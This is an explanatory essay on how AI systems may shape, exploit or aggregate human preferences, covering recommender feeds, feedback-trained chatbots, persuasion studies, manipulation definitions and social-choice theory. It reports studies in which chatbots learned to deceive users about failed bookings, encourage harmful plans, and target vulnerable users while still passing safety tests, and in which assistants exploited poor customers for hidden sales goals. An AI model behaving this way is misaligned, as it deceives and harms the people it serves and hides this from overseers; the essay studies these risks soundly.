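Which preferences count as "initial" also depends on when the developer starts measuring. If a company first surveys the reader after she has come to love outrage, her recorded preferences will favour outrage. If her interest later faded, the system would gain by reviving it. Surveying her regularly might not help, because each survey could record a taste that the feed had been maintaining.

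Serving a person's initial preferences doesn't guarantee that those preferences will last. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition pushes him into a poet's life, which he comes to hate. His initial preferences still imply that the assistant should keep him there, even though he now rates every period at −10.

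### How far ahead a system plans

One proposed safeguard is to stop systems from planning far ahead. Over *T* periods, always showing outrage scores 3(*T* − 2) by the reader's preferences at the time, while always showing news scores *T*. Outrage scores higher only if *T* is greater than 3, so a feed that plans three periods ahead scores no higher by changing her preferences.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for real-time reward. Suppose an action can permanently switch a person from one set of preferences to another, and the new set allows a higher average reward than the system could get by leaving her preferences unchanged. Then, over a long enough horizon, the best policy always involves influencing her.

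But a short horizon can also reward harmful influence, because it leaves out later effects. Clickbait gets clicks right away but makes people trust the site less over time. A recommender optimized only for the next click will keep showing it, while one optimized over a longer period will account for the lost trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. However, a longer horizon can also reward kinds of influence that take more time to work, so no single length is safe for every system.

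### Evidence from recommender systems

The model shows that a recommender could gain by changing people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that real recommenders may do this. It cites studies in which changes to recommendation algorithms affected people's moods, beliefs and preferences. It also notes that angry posts and clickbait spread as one would expect if recommenders had learned to exploit them, though supply and demand could partly explain this.

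*Constructive Alignment* cites two large experiments. In one, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people, and the emotions they expressed shifted. In the other, researchers had some people deactivate Facebook before the 2018 US election. Those people followed the news less, became less polarised and reported higher well-being. But the ranking experiments cited by Milli and colleagues found no significant change in political hostility.

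This is good evidence that platforms affect their users, but weak evidence that any platform has profited by making its users easier to satisfy. To show that, a researcher would need to know what people would have wanted without the platform's influence, and whether the change raised the system's score. Companies rarely give outsiders enough access to find out. Twitter, for example, published parts of its algorithm but not the weights of the models it uses.

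The meaning of "otherwise" is also unclear. The alternative to a ranked feed could be a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's app or no social media, and each would give a different estimate of how much the platform had changed people.

### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs-ups

Researchers can test the incentive more directly with a chatbot and users they control. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, then trained the chatbot towards the highest-rated answers and away from the lowest-rated.

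The experiments used four settings. In the therapy setting, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs or stealing, and the chatbot learned to encourage them. In the booking setting, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to ask whether the user really wanted to travel. In the third setting, users were unsure about trying something harmful for the first time, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks. The fourth setting covered political questions, and the chatbot learned to agree with users' views, even extreme ones. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

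Most people wouldn't reward a therapist for encouraging them to steal. So in further tests of the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues had only some users reward harmful encouragement, and gave those users backgrounds suggesting they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users were only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. It also learned to do this when the backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible.

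Average scores can miss this kind of harm. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable scored about the same as the original model.

The remedies worked only in part. In the therapy setting, mixing in safety examples did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. The examples did improve the chatbot's scores on safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations before training helped more in some settings. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

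These results date from 2024, and the models are small by current standards, though Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Because no real users took part, the experiment shows what training can do when ratings reward harm, but not how often people give such ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o update involved real users, but the cause of its sycophancy is uncertain.

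The experiment also provides little evidence about slow changes in what people want. Each conversation lasted one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce noticeably more harm. The chatbot mostly learned to exploit weaknesses that the simulated users already had.

### Hidden goals in newer models

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested 15 newer models as customer-service assistants in 540 everyday scenarios. They gave the models their goal through hidden instructions rather than through training on feedback. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended, then instructed it to promote the other one.

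In one scenario, an airline customer who says that money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. When it had no sales goal, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it recommended the voucher and gave her tight finances as the reason.

Fourteen of the 15 models promoted the hidden goal. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, did so in at most 2.1% of its replies. To check whether models were targeting vulnerable people, Jiang and colleagues paired each message with a control that stated the opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." Across the nine open-source models, the sales goal made models more likely to use a customer's situation against her, and this increase was 10.4 percentage points larger when she was short of money than when she wasn't. For emotional distress, the difference was 6.7 points. But models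 exploited customers less often when they admitted to knowing little than when they claimed to know a lot.

The customers' messages were scripted, so these figures measure what models write, not how people respond. In an experiment cited by Jiang and colleagues, participants' odds of choosing the inferior option rose five- to eightfold when their GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. Participants still rated these advisers as helpful, so a developer who relied on the ratings would have no reason to object to the advisers' behavior.

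A model that tries to manipulate people more often is not necessarily better at it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures attempts and success separately, in experiments on public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. A developer who tests only for manipulative language could therefore miss a model that rarely uses it but changes many decisions when it does.

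A company would learn more about a user from long use than from a single disclosure. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for training models on individuals' preferences, but concedes that such models could gradually shift those preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. It calls this "preference laundering" because the system's objectives would then appear to be the user's own wishes. The paper raises this as a risk and doesn't claim that anyone has measured it.

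### Changed minds and changed preferences

People can also change their minds or their behavior without changing what they want. Suppose a woman who cares about hospital waiting times starts to support a reform because an AI tells her it will shorten them. She has a new belief but the same preferences. If the AI instead led her to care less about waiting times and more about cost, her preferences would have changed. Her support for a policy might rise by the same amount in both cases.

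Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reported the largest recent experiments on AI persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026). Across four preregistered experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again.

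AI was more persuasive than every group of humans tested. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The fourth experiment measured behavior by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by about 21 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by about 7 pence.

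Much of this effect probably came from changed beliefs, since conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length. With those limits, it was no more persuasive than coached debaters. In the donation experiment, the AI was told to explain what a donation achieves. A donor who already cared about children could have given more because she now thought her money would help more of them.

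The influence may still have been harmful, because false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Whether people felt that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. A person who acts on a false belief may fail to get what she wanted all along.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again. Among those who rated the policies again five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they detected no effect on a new decision about whether to donate. If one conversation had given people a lasting new concern for the charity, that concern would probably have had some detectable effect on the new decision.

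One conversation of about 10 or 15 minutes doesn't seem to change most people much for long. The follow-up can't show what years of daily conversation would do, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest the real-world effect may depend on how often people talk to AI.

The dynamic-reward model doesn't separate changes in belief from changes in preference, since θ includes both. But they call for different remedies. If an AI has misled someone about a hospital reform, evidence may correct her belief, but there may be no mistake to correct if it has given her a taste for outrage.

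### What counts as manipulation

People often call unwelcome influence "manipulation". Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe manipulation in terms of incentive, intent, covertness and harm, but they find difficulties with each and don't settle on a single definition.

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would increase its reward in training. The outrage feed has such an incentive, worth 14 points of reward. But a system may never learn to act on its incentive. Manipulative behavior can also have other causes. For example, a language model may imitate manipulative characters in the novels it was trained on.

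A system has intent, in this sense, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This requires no claim about consciousness. One possible test is to block the system's usual tactic and see whether it finds another way to influence the person. Researchers don't yet agree on how to measure intent, but a definition that left out intent would count behaviour that a system tried once at random.

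Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires some covertness. When she knows about the influence, they call it persuasion if she meaningfully agrees to it and coercion if she doesn't. The reader of the outrage feed can see the outrage, but may not know that the feed shows it because it will change her tastes. It is unclear how much she would need to know before the influence stopped being covert.

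Under one definition of harm, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. The reader would have been better off with ten periods of news judged by her initial preferences, but worse off judged by her final ones. A developer therefore can't use a definition of manipulation that includes harm to decide which preferences to use, because the developer needs to know that before deciding whether there was any harm.

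### Separating outrage from string quartets

A good line between legitimate and illegitimate influence should rule out the outrage feed and allow the quartets. Banning all deliberate influence would rule out both, as well as software that puts maths exercises in the best order for learning, because that software is meant to change what students believe.

A developer could instead protect the preferences people would have had without the system. This also stops both changes if neither person would have changed on her own. It doesn't protect someone who was already drifting towards extremism, because the system could serve her increasingly extreme preferences without departing from that baseline.

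A more promising approach is to ask people what they want to want. Carroll and colleagues (2023) suggest that Facebook could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and that platforms could later ask users whether they approve of how they have changed. Approval afterwards isn't enough, because the reader who now loves outrage may well approve of the change. But before using the feed, she might have said she wanted to get into classical music, and she probably wouldn't have asked to become angrier.

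Asking people both before and after the change therefore distinguishes the two cases, even though their scores are the same. This works less well when people have never heard of something they would come to value. Companies also have little reason to honour a wish to use their products less. Some requests would still be troubling, such as a man asking an assistant to help him hate his former wife.

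*Constructive Alignment* accepts that AI will change people's preferences and proposes five conditions on how it may do so. A system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within these limits.

| Condition | What it requires | The outrage feed |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Her short-term wants, goals, commitments and values do not conflict too much over time | Fails if she still values staying calm, but may pass if that value changes too |
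| Reflective endorsement | Looking back at the end, she has little wish that things had gone differently | Passes, because she now values outrage at 3 |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences move no further or faster than a set limit, compared with a baseline | Fails if the limits are strict |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that affect her preferences do not grow on average | Fails if the stories mislead her about the facts |
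| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | Fails if it is unsure what she wants and makes news hard to find |

The conditions work better together than separately. A feed that hooked the reader on invented stories within two days would probably break the limits on both speed and factual error. A slower feed might stay within both limits by using accurate stories that made her angrier without making her beliefs less accurate. By the end, she might endorse the result and see no conflict with her other values.

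Bounded influence also treats playing quartets and showing outrage alike, since both change a person's tastes by the same amount in the same time. *Constructive Alignment* suggests varying the baseline, so an AI system used in education might be compared with a human tutor. A music course could then change a listener's tastes as much as a good teacher would. This gives the right answer only if someone has already decided that playing quartets is education and showing outrage isn't.

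The paper leaves the limits, measures and baselines for others to choose, and says that its five conditions are not the only correct ones. It also says that comparing people with how they would be without intervention is inadequate where their preferences already involve addiction, discrimination or violence.

A developer can apply some of these tests while assuming relatively little about how people should live. It can check whether a system's statements are true, whether users know how the system is trying to influence them, and whether they can easily leave. These checks would catch the booking chatbot and the airline assistant. They would be less useful against an honest feed that people knowingly chose and that slowly made them angrier. To object to that feed, a developer would have to say that anger is bad for its users, or that their earlier preferences should count for more than their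 later ones.

### Where European law draws the line

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act sets a narrower limit. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5 also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, if this distorts behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm.

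Both bans have applied since February 2025. Each covers distortion that is either the objective or the effect of the system, so a regulator doesn't always have to prove that anyone intended it.

The airline assistant used a customer's lack of money to sell her the worse option, which is close to what the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities describes. But a court would have to decide whether losing $270 is significant harm. Article 5 would be harder to apply to the outrage feed. It concerns distorted behaviour, so a regulator would have to identify something harmful that the reader did, or was likely to do, because the feed had changed what she wanted.

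## Combining the preferences of many people

Even if a developer knew exactly what each person wanted, and no system had tampered with those wants, people would still disagree. Someone has to decide how much each person's preferences count, and whether to count preferences for controlling or hurting others.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding preferences together rests on a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain how AI researchers use it. Suppose that every person's preferences obey the axioms of expected utility theory, so that a utility function can represent them, and that the AI system's preferences do too. Suppose also that everyone, including the system, agrees on how likely each outcome is. Finally, suppose that whenever everyone prefers one option to another, the system prefers it as well. The system's utility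 function must then be a weighted sum of everyone else's:

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + ... + wₙUₙ(x)

Here x is an outcome, U₁ is the first person's utility function, and w₁ is that person's weight, which is the same for every outcome.

To see why the assumptions lead to a sum, suppose a system multiplies two people's utilities instead, because its designers want it to favour equal outcomes. An outcome worth 2 to each person scores 4. The system could also toss a coin to decide which of them gets 3.1 and which gets 1.1. Both people prefer the toss, because each expects 2.1 from it. But the toss scores only 3.1 × 1.1 = 3.41 however the coin lands, so the system rejects it. A sum with positive weights always ranks one option above another if both people prefer it.

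An egalitarian could reply that the system is right to refuse the toss, since it is certain to leave one of them with only 1.1. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) traces debates about the theorem and fair distribution back to the 1960s. Another option is to multiply utilities (the Nash product), although *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) finds that most attempts to combine values in AI use some kind of sum or a majority vote.

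The theorem doesn't set the weights, so a system could give one person a weight of 1,000 and everyone else a weight of 1 and still satisfy it. Markets give more weight to people with more money, which raises its own problems. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, on the grounds that an impartial person would choose as if she had an equal chance of being anybody.

Giving everyone's utilities equal weight only makes sense if those utilities are on the same scale. Suppose Ana wants the office at 23 degrees and Ben wants it at 19. If each gets a utility of 1 from their preferred temperature and 0 from the other, the two temperatures have the same total. Multiplying all of Ben's utilities by ten wouldn't change any choice he makes, even between gambles, but it would give 19 degrees the higher total. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that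 anyone who adds utilities has to compare them between people. Ana's and Ben's choices for themselves can't show how their utilities compare, so the developer has to decide.

Differing beliefs cause another problem. Suppose two business partners are fighting over £10,000. They can split it equally, or they can go to court, where the winner will keep £8,000 after legal costs and the loser will get nothing. Each is 90% sure of winning, so each prefers an expected £7,200 from court to £5,000 from the split. But court loses them £2,000 between them whoever wins. A system that uses a single estimate of the odds, gives the partners equal weight and measures utility in pounds will therefore choose the split, even though both partners want to go to court.

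*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) notes that Harsanyi's theorem fails when people use their own subjective probabilities. One remedy is to assign everyone the same probabilities, such as the system's own. The system would then serve what people would want if they shared its beliefs, rather than what they actually want. Small departures from the theorem's assumptions matter less, because *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that the conclusion still holds approximately.

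### How a reward model counts votes

A developer who trains a reward model on many people's ratings also combines their preferences, usually without choosing any weights. A standard reward model doesn't receive the rater's identity, so it has to give each answer a single score however much the raters disagree. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that these scores rank the answers by a voting rule called the Borda count. An answer's Borda count is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers.

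The scores behave this way because a Bradley-Terry model gives each answer only one number, so it generally can't match the result of every contest. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

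Suppose a user asks whether to lend money to her brother. Answer A tells her not to. Answer B sets out the considerations on each side, and answer C does the same but rambles. Sixty percent of raters want a straight answer and rank the answers A, B, C, while the other 40% rank them B, C, A. In the usual form of Borda's rule, each rater gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their last. B then averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 points, A averages 1.2 and C averages 0.4.

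| Way of combining the rankings | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | 60% | 40% | 0% | A |
| Average Borda points | 1.2 | 1.4 | 0.4 | B |
| Bradley-Terry scores, with C set to 0 | 1.24 | 1.55 | 0 | B |
| Majority contests won | 2 | 1 | 0 | A |

The Bradley-Terry scores imply that only 42% of raters prefer A to B, but 60% do. Training a language model on these scores will push it towards B, although most raters put A first.

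B may still be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% rank A last. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda's rule favours broad acceptability over depth of support, which seems reasonable for a product that many people share. Critics often object that the rule favours bland answers over ones that some people love and others hate.

But a developer can use Borda's rule without knowing it, and small technical decisions can reverse the result. Many developers replace a split among raters with the majority's verdict before training, because they regard disagreement as noise. A then wins, since a majority prefers it to each of the others. A also wins if the comparisons leave out C, because it beats B 60–40.

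Near-duplicates can distort the scores in a similar way. A language model often writes the same answer many times in slightly different words, and each version adds another comparison. Halpern and colleagues describe a method that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble many others, but someone still has to decide how similar two answers must be to count as close.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% who want a straight answer falsely rank B last, reporting A, C, B, then B falls to 0.8 points and A wins.

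The Borda result assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, and that each answer's score can be set independently. Real reward models calculate all their scores from shared parameters. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and colleagues proved that a simple model of this kind can score one answer below another even when every rater preferred the first. The proof doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

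### How much people care

Rankings and majority votes also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US programme that helps low-income students pay for college. If 80% of users lose 1 unit of utility each from reading about the grants and the other 20% gain 50 each, including the information raises average utility by 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 units. But 80% of the ratings go against it, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

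If the low-income students gained only 2 units each, the average would be −0.4, and leaving the information out would be better on a utilitarian view. The ratings, however, would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utilities from comparisons like these, even with unlimited data. They also show that the usual method ranks answers by average utility if people's disagreements follow the same pattern for every answer. That condition isn't met here, because a few students have far more at stake in one answer than anyone else does.

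Developers could collect more information about raters' preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under some assumptions, two comparisons per rater instead of one are enough to work out how preferences vary across the population. The time a rater takes to choose can also be some evidence of how strongly she feels. For judgements of harm, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest recruiting raters from the people the harm would affect most, partly because they tend to know more about it. But giving strong preferences more weight risks giving the most influence to the people with the most extreme preferences.

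Siththaranjan and colleagues tested another approach on an Anthropic dataset in which some raters judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When tested on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on all the ratings preferred the harmful answer to a safe one 25% of the time. The researchers then trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, and judged each answer by the bottom of its range. This reduced the rate to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

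Judging an answer by the bottom of its range comes close to rejecting it whenever it fails the least favourable standard. That is sensible for jailbreaks, but it is a different rule for combining preferences, and the researchers had to choose it themselves because the ratings don't determine which rule to use.

### Hostile and meddling preferences

All these rules take people's preferences as they are, including their preferences about each other. If 1,000 people would each gain 1 unit of utility from seeing a neighbour humiliated, and the neighbour would lose 500, the equally weighted sum is higher if he is humiliated.

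Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that Harsanyi's theorem applies most naturally to what they call welfare preferences, which concern only a person's own life. But the feedback developers collect often mixes welfare preferences with other kinds. For example, users might say they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted stories, but still think, all things considered, that nobody should build one.

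In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), Harsanyi himself declined to count clearly antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy or malice. He thought utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards other people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt someone else.

Excluding spiteful preferences doesn't defer to people's preferences, because the exclusion applies whether or not they feel any goodwill. It also conflicts with the unanimity assumption in Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose two rivals would each pay a £100 fine to see the other fined too. Both prefer the fines, so unanimity requires the system to rank the fines above no fines, but a system that ignores spite won't. Someone also has to identify which preferences are spiteful, which can be hard because a man who wants a burglar punished may want revenge, justice, or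 both.

In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about what a person will have or enjoy herself, from external preferences, about what other people should have. He objected to counting external preferences because what people received would then depend on how much others liked or respected them.

Under Dworkin's test, each person still decides what she wants for her own life, and nobody has to judge which motives are malicious. But the test removes kind preferences along with cruel ones. If a woman who can walk wants ramps for people who can't, her wish isn't counted. Dworkin excluded such wishes because, if relatives' wishes counted, a child with a large family would get more than an orphan. He also admitted that preferences about one's own life can be hard to separate from preferences about other people's. A student may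 want white classmates for his own enjoyment, but only because of what he thinks of black people.

Robert Goodin's proposal in *Laundering Preferences* (1986) stays closest to what people want. He observed that people are reluctant to defend mean or selfish preferences in public, and often wish they didn't have them. If a man would be ashamed to explain why he doesn't want refugees living on his street, then ignoring his preference arguably respects his own standards.

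But what people will defend depends on who is listening. In a town where contempt for refugees is respectable, the man's preference would count after all. In a town where people consider homosexuality a disgrace, a gay man may not dare to defend his wish to live with his partner.

### What surveys find

Surveys record views that people are willing to tell a stranger, so they give some idea of what would pass a test like Goodin's. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, collect survey results on practices that AI developers publicly reject. They argue that an AI system that faithfully represented people's values would have to endorse these practices wherever most people support them. They would rather hold every system to fixed standards, such as honesty and lawfulness, even where most people disagree.

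| Topic | What Kazeev and Phan report | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Violent discipline | About 80% of children aged 2–14 worldwide experience it in a given month | What caregivers do |
| Physical punishment | About 30% of adults worldwide think children need it | What people believe |
| Same-sex relationships | Countries where most people reject them have well over 2 billion adults | The population of those countries, including people who disagree |
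| Jobs through connections | About 90% of people in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt say this is common | What people think happens |
| Bribery | Fewer than half of people in Iraq and Lebanon say taking a bribe is never justifiable | What people approve of |
| Public services in the EU | 68% say bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get some of them | What people think works |

Some of these figures don't measure support. A Jordanian who says employers hire their relatives may resent the practice, and Kazeev and Phan themselves describe going along with such practices as a rational adaptation to bad institutions. The 80% figure comes from UNICEF, which also counts shouting at a child as violent discipline, so the figure doesn't measure hitting alone.

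The evidence is better for particular countries than for the world. If about 30% of adults think children need physical punishment, most adults don't think so, although Kazeev and Phan note that in some countries most do. They also claim that supporters of several of the practices they discuss probably outnumber opponents worldwide, but they don't give totals for both sides.

People's opinions of a practice can also differ from how they want AI to respond to it. A mother who smacks her son may still want an AI assistant to suggest something better.

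Even so, Kazeev and Phan are right about the basic conflict. If most people in a country reject same-sex relationships, a system that matches local opinion will reject them too. Giving everyone equal weight won't protect gay people there, and neither will a more accurate survey.

### Representing disagreement within limits

One reply is that a system needn't choose a single set of values. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a model could represent disagreement instead. The table shows what each might mean for a parent who asks whether to smack her son.

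| Kind of pluralism | What the model does | What the parent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Presents every reasonable answer | The case against smacking, and the case for it if that counts as reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers from a chosen perspective | The advice of a particular culture or school of thought |
| Distributional | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Going by the 30% figure, a recommendation to smack him about three times in ten |

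Sorensen and colleagues see distributional pluralism as useful mainly for modelling what a population thinks, for example when researchers want to try out a survey. They acknowledge that the more popular a harmful opinion is, the more often such a model would repeat it.

Overton pluralism depends on what counts as reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. They add that developers may impose further restrictions, such as safety rules. If 30% of adults think children need physical punishment, that view would count as reasonable unless a developer ruled it out. Developers would likewise have to decide which perspectives a steerable model may adopt.

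Kazeev and Phan accept that pluralists recognise these limits, but object that the field often treats them as secondary. They also support Overton pluralism on questions where their own standards aren't at stake. So the two sides mostly disagree about where the limits should be and who should set them. Under pluralism, a developer has to override people's values less often, but still has to do it sometimes.

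In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should use social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, to decide whose feedback to collect and how to combine it. They suggest it could also help combine people's views into a written constitution for a model. People would then have a say in the limits themselves, but a majority that rejects same-sex relationships could vote for a constitution that also rejects them.

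Within the limits a developer sets, pluralism can often serve people better than a single ranking. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train several reward models for different groups, or adapt one model to each user. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead describes training a single small model to present several views. In the loan example, users who want a straight answer could get A and the rest could get B. Compared with giving everyone B, this would suit the first group better and change nothing for the second.

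This works because the answer mostly affects the person who asked. When a parent asks about smacking, the answer also affects a child who isn't part of the conversation.

### Those without a vote

Leaving someone out of Harsanyi's sum is the same as giving them a weight of zero. Young children, people who don't use AI, future generations and animals rarely or never rate a chatbot's answers. The unanimity assumption can then lead to decisions that harm them. If everyone alive wanted to drain an aquifer that people will need in 200 years, a system that counted only living people would have to rank draining it above preserving it.

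These groups can still count indirectly, because many people care about animals or about their own great-grandchildren. But how much they count depends on how much other people happen to care, which is what Dworkin objected to. His own rule would make things worse for them, because a developer who ignored external preferences to protect an unpopular minority would also ignore most of what people want for animals and future generations.

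Counting the preferences of animals and future people directly is harder. Animals have revealed preferences, and researchers have measured, for example, how hard hens will push against a weighted door to reach a nest. But a hen can't compare two answers from a chatbot, and putting her utilities on the same scale as Ana's is even harder than putting Ben's on that scale. People who don't exist yet have no preferences to collect, and what they come to want will depend partly on what people and AI systems do now.

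A developer could appoint someone to rate answers on behalf of animals and people not yet born, who can't do it themselves, much as Wales has a commissioner for future generations. But whoever took the job would have to decide what is good for them.

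## How serving present values could fix them in place

People who are not yet born will grow up among institutions and AI systems that reflect what people want today. If those systems also help to preserve today's values, later generations may find it hard to develop different ones. Value lock-in is a state in which a set of values becomes very hard to change for a long time. The worry that AI could cause it rests on three premises:

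1. Present values probably contain serious moral errors.
2. AI systems that serve present values will reinforce them.
3. That reinforcement could become very hard to reverse.

If all three premises are true, an AI that serves people's preferences well could stop them from correcting mistakes they would otherwise have noticed. But each premise needs its own support. Someone can be sure that people today are badly wrong about something and still doubt that chatbots do much to keep them wrong.

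### Are present values seriously mistaken?

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that we are probably taking part in some enormous wrong without realising it. As inductive evidence, he points out that most past societies kept slaves, fought wars of conquest, subjugated women or did something equally bad, and that most of their members thought they were behaving decently. Since they were as confident as we are, our confidence is weak evidence that we are behaving decently. We would have to be unusual to have avoided every mistake of this kind.

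One reply is that each correction leaves fewer errors to find. But reformers could have said the same in 1833, when Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the British Empire, and British women didn't get the vote on the same terms as men until 1928.

Williams also has an argument that doesn't depend on history. To avoid catastrophe, a society has to be right about many things at once, such as which beings matter morally, what is good for them and what we owe to strangers. Suppose there are ten such questions, each independent of the others, and we have a 95% chance of being right about each. The chance of being right about all ten is 0.95¹⁰, about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of at least one serious error. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how someone can be confident about each of her moral views and still expect to be wrong somewhere.

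These arguments give us a reason to doubt what most people want, but they also apply to developers, so they give us no reason to trust a company's values instead.

Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine a different reason for doubt, based on where values come from. Suppose you believe baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. It favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were correct. If people care little about other species because loyalty to one's own group was once advantageous, for example, then an AI that learns from their preferences will inherit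 an attitude that nobody has good reason to trust.

Dale and Saad acknowledge that philosophers disagree sharply about these arguments. The most ambitious version casts doubt on all our values, so it gives no guidance about what should replace them. Narrower versions are more plausible and leave us some values we can use to correct the rest. They point out that even an unsound argument can matter, because it can reasonably lower our confidence in our values. They also think the right target may depend on how much an AI can affect. A personal assistant that can significantly affect only its user may be fine following her preferences, but a system that could shape humanity's whole future shouldn't depend on one person's whims.

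A sceptic could object that calling a moral change such as the end of slavery "progress" means judging the later values better, and people usually use the later values to make that judgement. Any generation that does this will see history as moving towards its own views. Williams's argument seems especially vulnerable to this objection, because he uses our present values to identify past catastrophes and then concludes that those values are unreliable.

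But people can use their present values to judge that most earlier values were mistaken, and infer that their own are probably a little mistaken too. Some changes in values also count as corrections by standards that people already held. Many defenders of slavery relied on false claims about enslaved people, and many professed a belief in liberty that they didn't apply to those people. Dale and Saad add that even theories on which morality depends on human attitudes are under pressure to allow for moral progress, and therefore for moral error.

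A thorough relativist can reject the premise, but she may still dislike lock-in because it would deny later generations the freedom that earlier ones had to change their minds.

### A toy feedback loop

Mistaken values might fade without any help, so the argument also needs AI to reinforce them. A toy calculation shows one way this could happen. Suppose 60% of people hold some view. A model learns from them and returns the view in a sharper form. If *x* is the share of people who hold it, the share of the model's answers that favour it is

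x² / (x² + (1 − x)²)

This turns odds of 3 to 2 among people into odds of 9 to 4 in the model's answers, or about 69%. People then move halfway towards the model, and the model learns from them again.

| Round | People who hold the view | Model's answers that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 69% |
| 1 | 65% | 77% |
| 2 | 71% | 85% |
| 3 | 78% | 93% |
| 6 | 95% | Over 99% |

The view spreads because more people held it at the start, whether or not it is true. A view that starts at 40% falls to 35% in the first round and keeps falling.

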